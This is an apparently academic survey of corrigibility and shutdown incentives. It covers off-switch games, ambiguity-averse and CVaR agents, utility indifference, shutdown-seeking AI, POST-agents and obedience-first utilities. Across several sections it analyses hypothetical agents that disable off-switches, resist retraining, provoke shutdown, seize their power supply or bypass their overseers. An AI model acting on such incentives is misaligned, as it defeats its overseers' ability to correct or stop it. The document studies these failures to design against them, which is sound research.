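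It also matters what the AI is uncertain about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Such an AI might ask people about colours, but it would not treat their objections to paperclips as evidence. Pessimism would give it a reason to check the colour more carefully, but not to accept shutdown.

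Ivan Vendrov argues that fully updated deference is not a strong argument against making agents uncertain about their goals, though he allows that this approach may have other problems. Paul Christiano commented on Vendrov's argument that the main issue is what the agent will believe once it has all the evidence. If designers could write a learning procedure that always reached the right answer in the end, the loss of deference would do little harm. Many researchers doubt that designers can do this, and want agents that accept correction because the learning procedure might be wrong.

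*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes an agent that has come to regard its goal and its own competence as settled. To this agent, the human power to overrule it is only a risk to its goal, even if that goal is human welfare. It therefore has a reason to make people less likely to use their veto, which it could do without harming anyone. An agent that still expects human corrections to be useful has a reason to keep the veto in place.

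### When both sides have private information

In all these games, the human knows at least as much as the agent about whether the action is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something the other does not. They assume the human is perfectly rational, both sides want the same outcome, and asking is free. They still find cases where the best policy is for the agent to act without asking.

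In one example, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5, the computer crashes |
| Version 2.0 | −1, the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

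If the agent always waits, the user's best reply is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which yields an average of 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75 by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. Because the agent now asks only about modern code, the user can infer from being asked that the code is modern.

The dominance argument fails here because the user's decision no longer yields the better result in every state. A user with version 1.0 loses 3 units by stopping legacy code, and a user with version 2.0 loses 1 by allowing it. Both decisions are rational given what the user knows, but the agent would regard them as errors if it could see the whole table.

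A worst-case agent would respond to the same gap by doing less. Suppose the user still allows code only on version 2.0. With legacy code, acting and waiting could each lose 1, so a strict maximin agent switches itself off. With modern code, waiting yields 0 or 5, so the agent is willing to wait. If it does, it averages 1.25, which is less than the best policy but more than always waiting, and it never bypasses the user. Once again, a low score for being off would make the cautious agent resist instead of stopping. If failing to delete the files scored −2, the agent would run legacy code without asking, because the worst result of that is only −1.

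Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, but giving the human only part of the missing information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent does best by always waiting if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the whole number, the agent does best by running one type of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 1.33, but the agent defers less. In other examples, making the agent less informed or letting it send the user one more message also reduces deference.

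These policies give the user the best average result, so a failure to defer is harmful only if the payoffs leave out something the user cares about. Garber and colleagues warn that such omissions are likely because simple payoffs rarely capture everything people want. They do not establish how often their examples would occur in practice.

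## Why ambiguity-averse agents may want to lock in choices

An ambiguity-averse agent may refuse free information, even from a human it is supposed to defer to, because it foresees that the information will make it drop a plan it now thinks best. For the same reason, it may want to lock in its choice before the information arrives.

### A plan the agent will not carry out

An ambiguity-averse agent can prefer, in advance, a different choice from the one it will later make. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows this with an extension of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn problem. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins a prize worth 1. If not, the agent must bet on red or black, and wins the same prize if the bet is correct.

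Suppose the agent maximises its lowest expected utility and considers every mixture possible, from no black balls to 60. A plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which is true of 60 of the 90 balls whatever the mixture. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which may be true of only 30.

Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set. If the urn holds b black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + b). This lies between 1/3 and 1, so the chance of black lies between 0 and 2/3.

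| When the agent compares the bets | Guaranteed chance with black | Guaranteed chance with red |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| After learning "not yellow" | 0 | 1/3 |

The agent therefore plans to bet on black but then bets on red. Before the news, having fewer black balls in the urn didn't lower the plan's chance of winning, because each missing black ball was replaced by a yellow one, which also won. The agent switches because the news removes that protection.

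An agent that foresees the switch values keeping the choice open at 1/3 of the prize and committing to black at 2/3, so it would pay up to a third of the prize to bind itself. The conflict remains when there is less ambiguity. If the share of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2, the range Epstein and Schneider use, the worst-case chance of winning beforehand is 2/3 for black and 1/2 for red. Afterwards it is 1/3 for black and 0.4 for red.

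An agent that doesn't foresee the switch can do worse. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes this kind of choice. The agent can take a free ticket that wins on red or yellow, or pay 0.05 to keep its options open until it learns whether the ball is yellow. It pays because it plans to bet on black, but then bets on red instead. It ends up with 0.05 less than the free ticket would have paid, whichever ball is drawn.

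An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem. A yellow draw adds the same expected utility to both plans, so the agent prefers black before the news if and only if it prefers black after it. A strict maximin agent also has no reason to give anything up to bind its later choices. A plan's overall worst case is the lowest of its worst cases across the possible pieces of news, so choosing the best worst case at each later point can't lower it. In the urn example, either bet can lose, so both score zero throughout.

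Rules between these extremes are more prone to inconsistency over time. Giang (2012), in *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, notes that the Hurwicz criterion, a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, has this problem. Suppose the weights are equal and a bet yields 1 if A is false and either 0 or 1 if A is true. Judged all at once, the bet is worth 0.5. Judged in stages, it is worth 0.5 if A is true and 1 if A is false, which averages to 0.75. Giang points out that artificial agents need such calculations to agree, since planners routinely solve large problems by working backwards from the end.

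### Paying to stay ignorant

If nobody told the agent whether the ball was yellow, it would bet on black and keep its 2/3 chance of winning, so it would pay up to a third of the prize not to be told. Peter Wakker argued in 1988 that aversion to information is typical of theories that depart from expected utility. Lara Buchak analysed one form of this aversion, which Neth says arises because an agent that cares especially about bad outcomes gives extra weight to the chance that the evidence will be misleading.

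News can also make an agent less certain, whatever the news is. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied this effect, called dilation, in 1993. Suppose an action has a known 50% chance of being worth 40 and a 50% chance of being worth −20. An overseer will say whether the action is good, and the agent knows only that the answer has between a 20% and a 90% chance of being right, whether or not the action is good.

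| What the agent hears | Chance that the action is good | Lowest expected value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 10 |
| "Good" | 20% to 90% | −8 |
| "Bad" | 10% to 80% | −14 |

The agent switches itself off after either answer and scores 0. It would act if it heard nothing, so it would give up as much as 10 points to avoid asking. An expected-utility maximiser that put the overseer's reliability at 55% would act after either answer and lose nothing by listening.

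Dilation occurs in this example only if the agent's range for the overseer's reliability extends below 50%, which is an unusually bad opinion of the overseer. The agent can still be averse to asking when the whole range is above 50%. If it thinks the overseer is right between 60% and 90% of the time, it would act on "good" and stop on "bad", but in advance that plan guarantees only 8. It becomes willing to listen once it can rule out a reliability below two-thirds.

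This matters for deference when the agent must wait for a report and then choose for itself. It may prefer to sign the contract or delete the alternatives before the report arrives. Its overseers would then be reviewing a decision it can no longer change. Overseers could remove this motive by letting the agent register a plan for what it will do after each possible report, and then holding it to that plan. In the urn example, an agent bound by such a plan has no reason to avoid the news.

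### CVaR before and after a review

An agent that maximises CVaR over a whole task can also change its mind, including about its off-switch. Suppose alpha is 50% and there is a 50% chance that overseers will review the agent partway through its task. Without a review, it scores 100. With a review, it has a 50% chance of being shut down and scoring 0, and otherwise scores 100. Once the overseers announce a review, the agent can disable its off-switch, which guarantees it a score of 40.

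| When the agent compares its options | Leave the switch alone | Disable it if a review comes |
|---|---|---|
| Before it knows about the review | 50 | 40 |
| After the announcement | 0 | 40 |

Before the announcement, the worst half of cases under the first option contains as many full scores as shutdowns. Afterward, the agent looks at the worst half of the remaining cases, which contains only shutdowns, so it disables the switch instead of accepting the review as planned.

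The change occurs because CVaR evaluates choices as if an adversary could raise the probabilities of bad outcomes, at most doubling them when alpha is 50%. At the start, the adversary uses all of this doubling to make the review certain. When the agent recalculates after the announcement, the adversary can double probabilities again, which is enough to make shutdown certain.

Nested risk measures repair the inconsistency by renewing the multiplier at every stage from the beginning. The agent works backwards, using

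V(t) = CVaR[ r(t) + V(t + 1) ],

where r(t) is the return at stage t, V(t + 1) is the value of what follows, and the CVaR at each stage uses only the information available then. In the example, leaving the switch alone is worth 0 after the announcement, so it is worth 0 beforehand too, while disabling the switch is worth 40 at both times. The plan and the later choice now agree, but they agree on resistance.

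Nesting also makes an agent more pessimistic as the number of stages grows. With alpha at 50%, two stages can let the worst quarter of cases determine the value, and ten stages can let a case with a 1-in-1,024 chance determine it. Having an agent recalculate hourly instead of daily could therefore make it more cautious even if alpha stays the same.

Entropic risk needs no such repair if the agent applies it to an undiscounted total return X, because

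E[exp(−θX)] = E[ E[exp(−θX) | news] ].

The calculation gives the same answer whether it is done in one step or in stages. The agents with exponential utility that Forethought recommends maximise expected utility, so they too can carry out their plans without binding themselves.

### What consistency costs

According to Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad*, the general problem is that an agent can't fully combine unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity with both dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Dynamic consistency means that the agent still wants to carry out its plan when the time comes, and consequentialism means that its later choices depend only on what can still happen. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) reports that experiments commonly find that people violate dynamic consistency under ambiguity.

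Epstein and Schneider restrict the agent's attitudes to ambiguity instead. They prove that a maxmin agent that satisfies both other properties must have a *rectangular* set of distributions and update each distribution by Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent will learn which of several events has occurred. If P and Q are in a rectangular set, the set also contains the distribution that takes the probability of each event from P and the conditional probabilities given that event from Q.

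To make the urn's set rectangular, the agent has to combine beliefs about different urns. Under one distribution, there are no yellow balls. Under another, there are no black balls, so a ball that isn't yellow must be red. Combining the two gives a distribution in which every ball is red, although the agent knows that exactly a third are. With this distribution in the set, a plan to bet on black guarantees 0, while a plan to bet on red still guarantees 1/3. The agent now follows its plan, but that plan is to bet on red, when it originally planned to bet on black.

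Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback and conclude that dynamic consistency is a doubtful requirement in the urn example. They consider it natural when beliefs concern one step at a time, as with a random walk whose chance of rising at each step could be anywhere in a fixed range. Robust Markov decision processes in which the adversary chooses afresh at each step have this structure, so agents that plan with them avoid the conflict.

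Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent expects to learn. The original set would already be rectangular if the agent expected to learn whether the ball was red. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) shows that introducing an information structure can increase the ambiguity an agent perceives. Scheduling a report could therefore make such an agent more pessimistic even before the agent reads it.

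Other models of ambiguity face related restrictions. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) finds a condition similar to rectangularity for agents that weight many scenarios instead of looking only at the worst. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard monotonicity condition, agents that value consumption over time recursively must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion. This means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome doesn't change how averse to ambiguity they are.

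Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) give up consequentialism in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*. Their agent updates only some of its distributions, chosen so that its original plan remains best. In the urn example, it could keep only the mixtures with at least 30 black balls. When it learns that the ball is not yellow, black guarantees a 1/2 chance of winning and red guarantees 1/3, so the agent bets on black as planned.

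If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red, and it would have to keep different mixtures after the same news. When Hanany and Klibanoff add a hedge that pays 19/36 on either colour, no single set of updated beliefs supports both plans. A belief that red and black are equally likely would seem to fit both plans without the hedge, but an agent with that belief would switch to the hedge once it was available, although its original plan was better by its original standard.

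Their approach resembles resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990. A resolute agent follows its plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would choose differently when considering the later decision in isolation. It bets on black as planned, without changing its beliefs about the urn.

Consistent planning gives up dynamic consistency. The agent predicts its own later choices and picks the best plan that it will follow. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, adds a safe option to a version of the urn. In the colours used here, the agent can swap the bet on red or black for a sure 1/2 if the ball isn't yellow. It would prefer to commit to black, which guarantees 2/3, but it foresees that it will bet on red, which guarantees 1/3. It therefore takes the safe option, which guarantees 1/2. So an agent that can't commit to its later choices may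 lock in an inferior option to prevent its later self from choosing.

| Approach | Bet after "not yellow" | Most it would pay beforehand to bind itself to black | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular set | Red | 0 | Considers urns it knows to be impossible |
| Plan-dependent updating | Black | 0 | Draws different conclusions from the same news |
| Resolute choice | Black | 0 | Acts against its later ranking |
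| Consistent planning | Red, unless bound | 1/3 | Pays for commitment or ignorance |

Only the consistent planner has a motive to lock in its choice. Ambiguity aversion alone doesn't create that motive, because the agent must also foresee that it will change its mind and have no internal way to prevent this.

### Whether the conflict is a mistake

In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard these costs as evidence against treating ambiguity aversion as rational. Their test is whether people would still stand by their choices after someone explained the consequences. They think anyone who paid to avoid free information should be embarrassed. A smoker has good reason to throw away cigarettes, because argument won't remove the craving, but an agent constructs its own model of uncertainty and can change it if it dislikes the results.

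They make a similar objection to plan-dependent updating. Suppose the prize is 10 and the agent wins on yellow only if it pays a fee in advance. If the fee is below 3.33, it pays and later bets on black. If the fee is higher, it declines and later bets on red. The news and the remaining bets are the same in both cases, so the agent is letting an irrelevant past payment affect its choice.

Siniscalchi replies that an agent who refuses the news is trading the value of information against the value of commitment, not showing a dislike of information. If the agent could commit to a plan for every possible report, information could never hurt it, because it could plan to ignore the report. In one of Siniscalchi's examples, adapted to the urn here, an uninformed agent has to choose between a ticket for red or yellow and a ticket for black alone. With the news, it could bet on yellow when the ball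 is yellow and on black otherwise. Committing to that plan would raise its guaranteed chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Without commitment, it would bet on red after "not yellow", and the news would be worth nothing.

Siniscalchi replies that the fee only determines which plan is best, and that an agent designed to follow plans is supposed to let them influence its later choices. But Siniscalchi shares some of the misgivings about this approach. After identical news, it can make an agent treat the odds as ambiguous in one problem and precise in another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ambiguity comes from a lack of information.

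Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the critics test agents against the wrong set of possible reports. An agent that seems inconsistent may have expected to learn the exact colour, or nothing at all, instead of only whether the ball was yellow. Hill shows that an agent can make Ellsberg's choices and still be consistent, if consistency is judged against the reports it planned for. Such an agent refuses information only when accepting it would compromise other information it expected to receive.

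This is a good defence of people whose expectations an observer has to infer. It is less useful to a designer who has programmed an agent with a set of distributions, an updating rule and an exact list of possible reports. If the set of distributions isn't rectangular, the agent can make the switch in the urn example regardless of how its beliefs are best interpreted.

### From binding oneself to resisting modification

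Software can bind itself in more ways than a person can. An agent might delete an option, hand a decision to a fixed program, or rewrite its own updating rule, which is close to what Al-Najjar and Weinstein recommend. None of the economic models includes an overseer who can retrain the agent, so applying them to modification requires a further argument.

An agent that wants to lock in a choice may also resist retraining, because retraining changes what it will do later. Suppose the agent has bound itself to bet on black, but there is a known 30% chance that its overseers will retrain it to bet on red. Its guaranteed chance of winning falls from 2/3 to about 57%, so it would pay up to a tenth of the prize to block retraining. The retrained agent would still want the prize but would respond differently to the news. The realistic agents that Everitt and colleagues described objected to changes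 in their goals. An agent that wants to protect a plan can also object to a change that leaves its goals unchanged, such as a correction to how it handles evidence.

Retraining can also give the agent the commitment it wants. If the overseers would train it to keep to black, an agent that couldn't bind itself would pay up to a third of the prize for that training. So an agent can want to control its future self without wanting to keep other people from changing it.

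An agent can even want to bind itself to comply. In the CVaR example, it plans to leave the off-switch alone but foresees that it will disable the switch once a review begins. Before the review, it would give up as much as 10 to prevent this, for instance by handing its overseers the only key. With different figures, an agent using the same rule has a reason to bind itself to resist.

| Quantity | First case | Second case |
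|---|---|---|
| Score without a review | 100 | 50 |
| Chance that a review ends in shutdown | 50% | 20% |
| Score after disabling the switch | 40 | 55 |
| Beforehand: leave alone or disable | 50 or 40 | 40 or 50 |
| After the announcement: leave alone or disable | 0 or 40 | 60 or 55 |
| What it would pay to bind itself to do | Comply | Resist |

In both cases the chance of a review is 50%, and the agent scores 100 if it survives one. In the second case, an ordinary run scores less than a reviewed run in which the agent disables the switch. When the agent makes its plan, the worst half of outcomes therefore includes a possible shutdown but not the points lost by disabling the switch. After the announcement those lost points count, and the agent prefers to risk the review.

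Nesting the risk measure removes both agents' wish to bind themselves by adopting the later preference, so the first agent plans to resist and the second plans to comply. Resolute choice keeps the earlier preference, so the first agent complies during the review as it had planned, and the second disables the switch although it would now prefer to leave it alone. Making an agent consistent doesn't make it corrigible, so a designer has to check which of the two conflicting preferences the remedy preserves.

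How an agent binds itself also affects whether its overseers can correct it. They can still retrain an agent that destroys its own tool for tampering with the switch, but not one that freezes its whole policy, even if it wanted only to prevent a single change of mind. Designers could make agents less inclined to take such broad measures by offering narrow ones, like the enforced plans described above. But overseers who want to be able to correct a mistaken plan can't promise to enforce it in every case. An agent that expects them to override the plan in a way that lowers its guaranteed score still has some reason to seek a commitment they can't undo.

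## Designs that change how an agent ranks shutdown

An agent has little reason to bind itself against its overseers unless its objective ranks shutdown or modification low. Designers can try to set that ranking directly by compensating the agent for a shutdown, making shutdown its goal, removing its preferences about how long it runs, or putting obedience ahead of everything else. The papers that propose these four designs mostly assume an agent that averages over possible outcomes. Except where credited to a paper, this section's results for worst-case rules are inferences from the published designs and use invented numbers.

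### Paying the agent for a shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed a version of it. The agent acts, its overseers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, scores the normal task, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is its first action and

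f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Expected utility is then the same with or without a press, so the agent won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. Neither term depends on the agent's second action, so after a press the agent still does best by shutting down.

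This balance can fail when the agent considers a set of probabilities. Suppose a project scores 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and designers put the chance of success at 60%. If shutdown scores 0, the agent receives 60 as compensation for being shut down. A maxmin agent that thinks the chance of success is between 40% and 80% values continuing at 40. It would give up as much as 20 to be shut down, because it prefers the certain compensation to a project it values at the lowest chance of success.

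Designers can restore the balance by using the agent's own rule to calculate the compensation. Let m be the lowest expected value of continuing across the agent's set of distributions, and set the compensation for a press to m. Under every distribution, the agent's expected value is then an average of m and a value at least as high, and under the most pessimistic distribution it is exactly m. The agent's worst-case value is therefore m whatever the chance of a press, even if the agent is unsure of that chance.

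The same repair doesn't work for CVaR. In the next table, the compensation equals what each agent thinks continuing is worth.

| Rule | Compensation | Value if a press is certain or impossible | Value if a press has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Maxmin expected utility, 40% to 80% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.05 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 20 | 20 | 12 |
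| Maximin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 10% chance of a press, the CVaR agent's worst half of cases contains 36 percentage points of failures, 10 of presses and 4 of successes. If a press were impossible, it would contain 10 points of successes. The agent would give up as much as 8 to disable the switch, or the same amount to guarantee a press, because it is indifferent between the two outcomes but prefers either one to uncertainty about which will happen.

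Utility indifference has another fault, even for an expected-utility maximiser. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any utility, however little, to make the systems it builds obey shutdown commands. If it writes software for construction machinery, for instance, it won't take even a moment to make the machines stop safely, because the compensation cancels any loss that a bad shutdown would cause. The maxmin version has the same fault, since its value also depends only on what happens when the shutdown button isn't pressed.

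The other fault is an incentive to "manage the news". In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. If the button isn't pressed, the coin must then have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10, compared with 5 for watching the toss. The incentive is stronger for a maximin agent whose compensation is also calculated by maximin. It values watching at 0 and the arm at 10, so it would give up twice as much as the first agent to build the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might fix this, but they consider the disobedient machinery a harder problem.

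### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down and placing obstacles in its way. Its overseers might lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer access in return for useful work. If the AI learns to hack, it can open the safe and shut itself down, and it will do that rather than harm people. The goal therefore acts as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. Goldstein and Robinson also think shutdown is easier to define and reward than a goal such as human flourishing.

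This agent treats running forever as ruin. Soares and colleagues objected that it may provoke or manipulate people into shutting it down. For example, an AI meant to draw cute animals might draw disturbing ones instead. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this failure is safe because people can shut the AI down and adjust the next version. They also suggest responding to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI with too little computing power to keep manipulating people but delays the full shutdown it is designed to seek.

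A worst-case rule makes provocation more tempting to a shutdown-seeking agent if it trusts people to shut it down in alarm more than it trusts them to keep a promise to do so. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% to 100% chance that people will shut it down after it finishes its work, and an 84% to 90% chance that they will do so after it commits an outrage. An agent that uses the midpoints does the work, since 90% is more than 87%. A maxmin agent compares the minimums, 80% and 84%, and commits the outrage. Slowing the shutdown that follows an outrage would deter it if the delay reduced the value of shutdown by more than about 5%.

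The agent may also want to make sure its shutdown succeeds. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* raises the concern that the agent could first make major changes in the world, or create other AIs to check that it had really stopped. Suppose an immediate shutdown scores 0, each day of delay subtracts 1, and running forever scores −1,000. The shutdown button has a 1% chance of failing permanently. The agent could spend 50 days taking control of its power supply before pressing it.

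| Rule | Press now | Prepare first, no chance of failure | Prepare first, 2% chance that people stop it and keep it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | −10 | −50 | −69 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −200 | −50 | −430 |
| Maximin | −1,000 | −50 | −1,000 |

The expected-utility maximiser presses the button at once, while both cautious agents prepare first if preparation is certain to work. Goldstein and Robinson consider whether an AI might try to disempower humanity before shutting down. They answer that trying to do so might lead people to block the shutdown, so an ordinary shutdown attempt is more reliable. The last column supports this reply for the CVaR agent, which would prepare only if the chance of failure were below about 0.8%. The maximin agent is indifferent, because either choice could leave it running forever.

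Goldstein and Robinson accept that an agent designed to want shutdown may also resist attempts to remove that goal, including retraining, since without the goal it is less likely to shut down. If retraining has any chance of producing a successor that runs forever, a maximin agent would accept any smaller loss to prevent the retraining.

Conitzer adds useful work as a secondary objective, for when the agent can't shut itself down. The button sits between two sandboxes, which are barriers meant to contain the AI. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability lets the AI out, and the outer one is as strong as possible. Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this arrangement would never create a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that:

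- for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- developers test an AI between those two levels before building a stronger one;
- that AI escapes and presses the button immediately;
- developers then stop building stronger AIs.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and the cautious agents that prepare first break the third.

Another worry is that the agent would waste its time looking for a way to escape instead of working. Conitzer expects designers can arrange matters so that the agent is soon better off giving up. A strict maximin agent would give up immediately if no method of escape were certain to work, because all its options would tie on the primary goal. But it would also ignore a button that worked 99.9% of the time and carry on with its secondary objective, so the tripwire would fail.

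### Removing preferences about length

Making an agent exactly indifferent to shutdown is hard because any small improvement to a longer run can make the agent prefer it. To avoid this problem, Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving agents Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time before shutdown. A POST-agent may prefer more paperclips to fewer over trajectories of the same length, but it has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, however many paperclips either yields. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

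This doesn't make the agent resist shutdown at random. In practice, resisting and complying both leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a later one, so the agent chooses between different probabilities of running for the same lengths of time. Thornley compares it to someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream and so won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. The agent likewise never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths, a condition called Neutrality.

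In Thornley's example, resisting costs one paperclip at the first step.

| When shutdown comes | If the agent allows it | If the agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| After one step | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 0 paperclips |
| After two steps | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2. A neutral agent compares the options at each length and allows shutdown, because doing so yields one more paperclip at both lengths.

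Neutrality alone leaves many choices open, such as whether to give up 1 unit now for 3 later. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uₗ(Xₗ) > Σ uₗ(Yₗ),

where Xₗ is what option X yields if the run has length l, uₗ is the expected utility at that length, and the sum covers every possible length. The agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes. Designers can set the relative scales of the uₗ, so it can act as if early shutdown were unlikely and make long-term investments.

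A worst-case rule can't rank all of a POST-agent's possible runs together, because that would require comparing runs of different lengths, but it can rank runs of the same length. Doubt about the chance of shutdown then has no effect, since the agent ignores that chance. But a strict maximin agent may overlook the paperclips it would lose by resisting shutdown. Suppose a fire could destroy all the paperclips at either length. The worst outcome is 0 paperclips whether the agent allows shutdown or resists, so it chooses at random and sometimes resists. If the chance of fire is 10%, a CVaR agent that averages the worst 20% of cases still takes the loss from resisting into account and allows shutdown.

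An agent that applies maximin across the lengths, judging each option by its lowest-scoring length, still allows shutdown in the table, but it refuses to invest. It chooses 1 unit now over 3 units later because the investment yields nothing if shutdown comes first.

Thornley accepts that Neutrality can fail when successful resistance would reveal something useful. For example, an agent may resist if surviving after resisting would show that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 2. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore hardly try, and in the example its chance of avoiding early shutdown rises by only 0.01 percentage points. Pessimism can also help, because a maxmin agent that expects between 2 and 18 paperclips counts only 2 and allows shutdown.

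Neutral agents can manage the news too, for instance by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only if a coin toss goes well. In Thornley's figures, the robot raises the agent's expected score in the longer runs from 2.5 to about 3.3. A maximin agent gains nothing from it, because the worst score in those runs is 2 with or without the robot. Thornley expects the resources that such commitments require to deter most agents, and notes that overseers can increase the amount required.

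### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to choose run lengths at random. The agents collected coins in small gridworlds, each with a button that delayed the end of the run. In the main example, an agent that left the button alone could reach a coin worth 2, and one that pressed it could reach a coin worth 3. The reward for a coin of value c in run i of a series was

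λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where N is how often the agent has already chosen this length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. The constant λ was 0.9. If an agent has chosen the long run 8 times out of 10, the multiplier is about 0.73 for another long run and 1.37 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate deliberately and does best by choosing at random.

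Thornley and colleagues trained 10 agents with this reward and 10 with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length. This entropy is 1 when the agent chooses two lengths equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

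| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Designed for POST | 0.9945 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents pressed the delay button almost every time, and the other agents pressed it about half the time. In another test without the division by m, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered up to ten times as much as the other.

These results show that the training method can make agents choose randomly between lengths, but not that the agents would refuse to give something up for a better chance of survival, because the gridworlds contained no chance events. The agents also stored their policies in tables instead of neural networks. Thornley and colleagues plan to test both points. Thorstad describes a 2026 follow-up by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, in which deep-learning agents reached nearly the best possible scores on both measures.

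### Putting obedience first

Another approach makes disobedience the ruinous outcome. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five separate utilities and adds them with weights α₁ to α₅, from highest to lowest:

1. deference, which scores +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off;
2. keeping the off-switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
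4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task, with a score between −B and B.

The main condition on the weights is α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅. Nayebi proves that, with this and two similar conditions, every optimal policy in a one-round off-switch game waits for approval whenever it can, tells the truth and leaves the switch usable. The result holds even if the human is irrational or poorly informed.

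Nayebi's theorem concerns expected utility, but its deference part extends to worst-case rules because the deference score depends only on the agent's own move. With B at 10, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. If waiting keeps the switch usable but goes as badly as possible in every other respect, it scores 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. Acting alone scores at most −43 + 22 + 10 = −11. Waiting therefore scores higher in every state, so every rule considered so far chooses it.

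This depends on B being correct. Suppose being switched off in the middle of an operation has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 200, although the designer assumed that no loss could exceed 10. An expected-utility maximiser still waits. For a maximin agent, waiting could score −135, while acting alone scores at least −119 even if it does badly on all five utilities, so the agent bypasses its overseers because of an outcome that the designer thought impossible.

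Nayebi also proves that failures stay rare when the agent learns its utilities with small errors and plans imperfectly. The result extends to many rounds, and to agents that create other agents, provided the new agents inherit the same utilities. For many rounds, the smallest safety margin, which is less than α₄, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that is more than 4α₄. This is possible only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, so the many-round guarantee covers only agents that care very little about the future.

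Nayebi points out that obedience doesn't ensure good results. The proof that people benefit in the one-round game assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than stopping, and that stopping immediately does no harm on average. If someone has tampered with an agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave, although Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps are feasible.

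Any finite penalty for evading shutdown can fail if the task matters more than the designer expected. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for making evasion infinitely worse than any loss on the task. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains outweigh any large loss. A lexicographic utility lacks this property because it ranks options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties.

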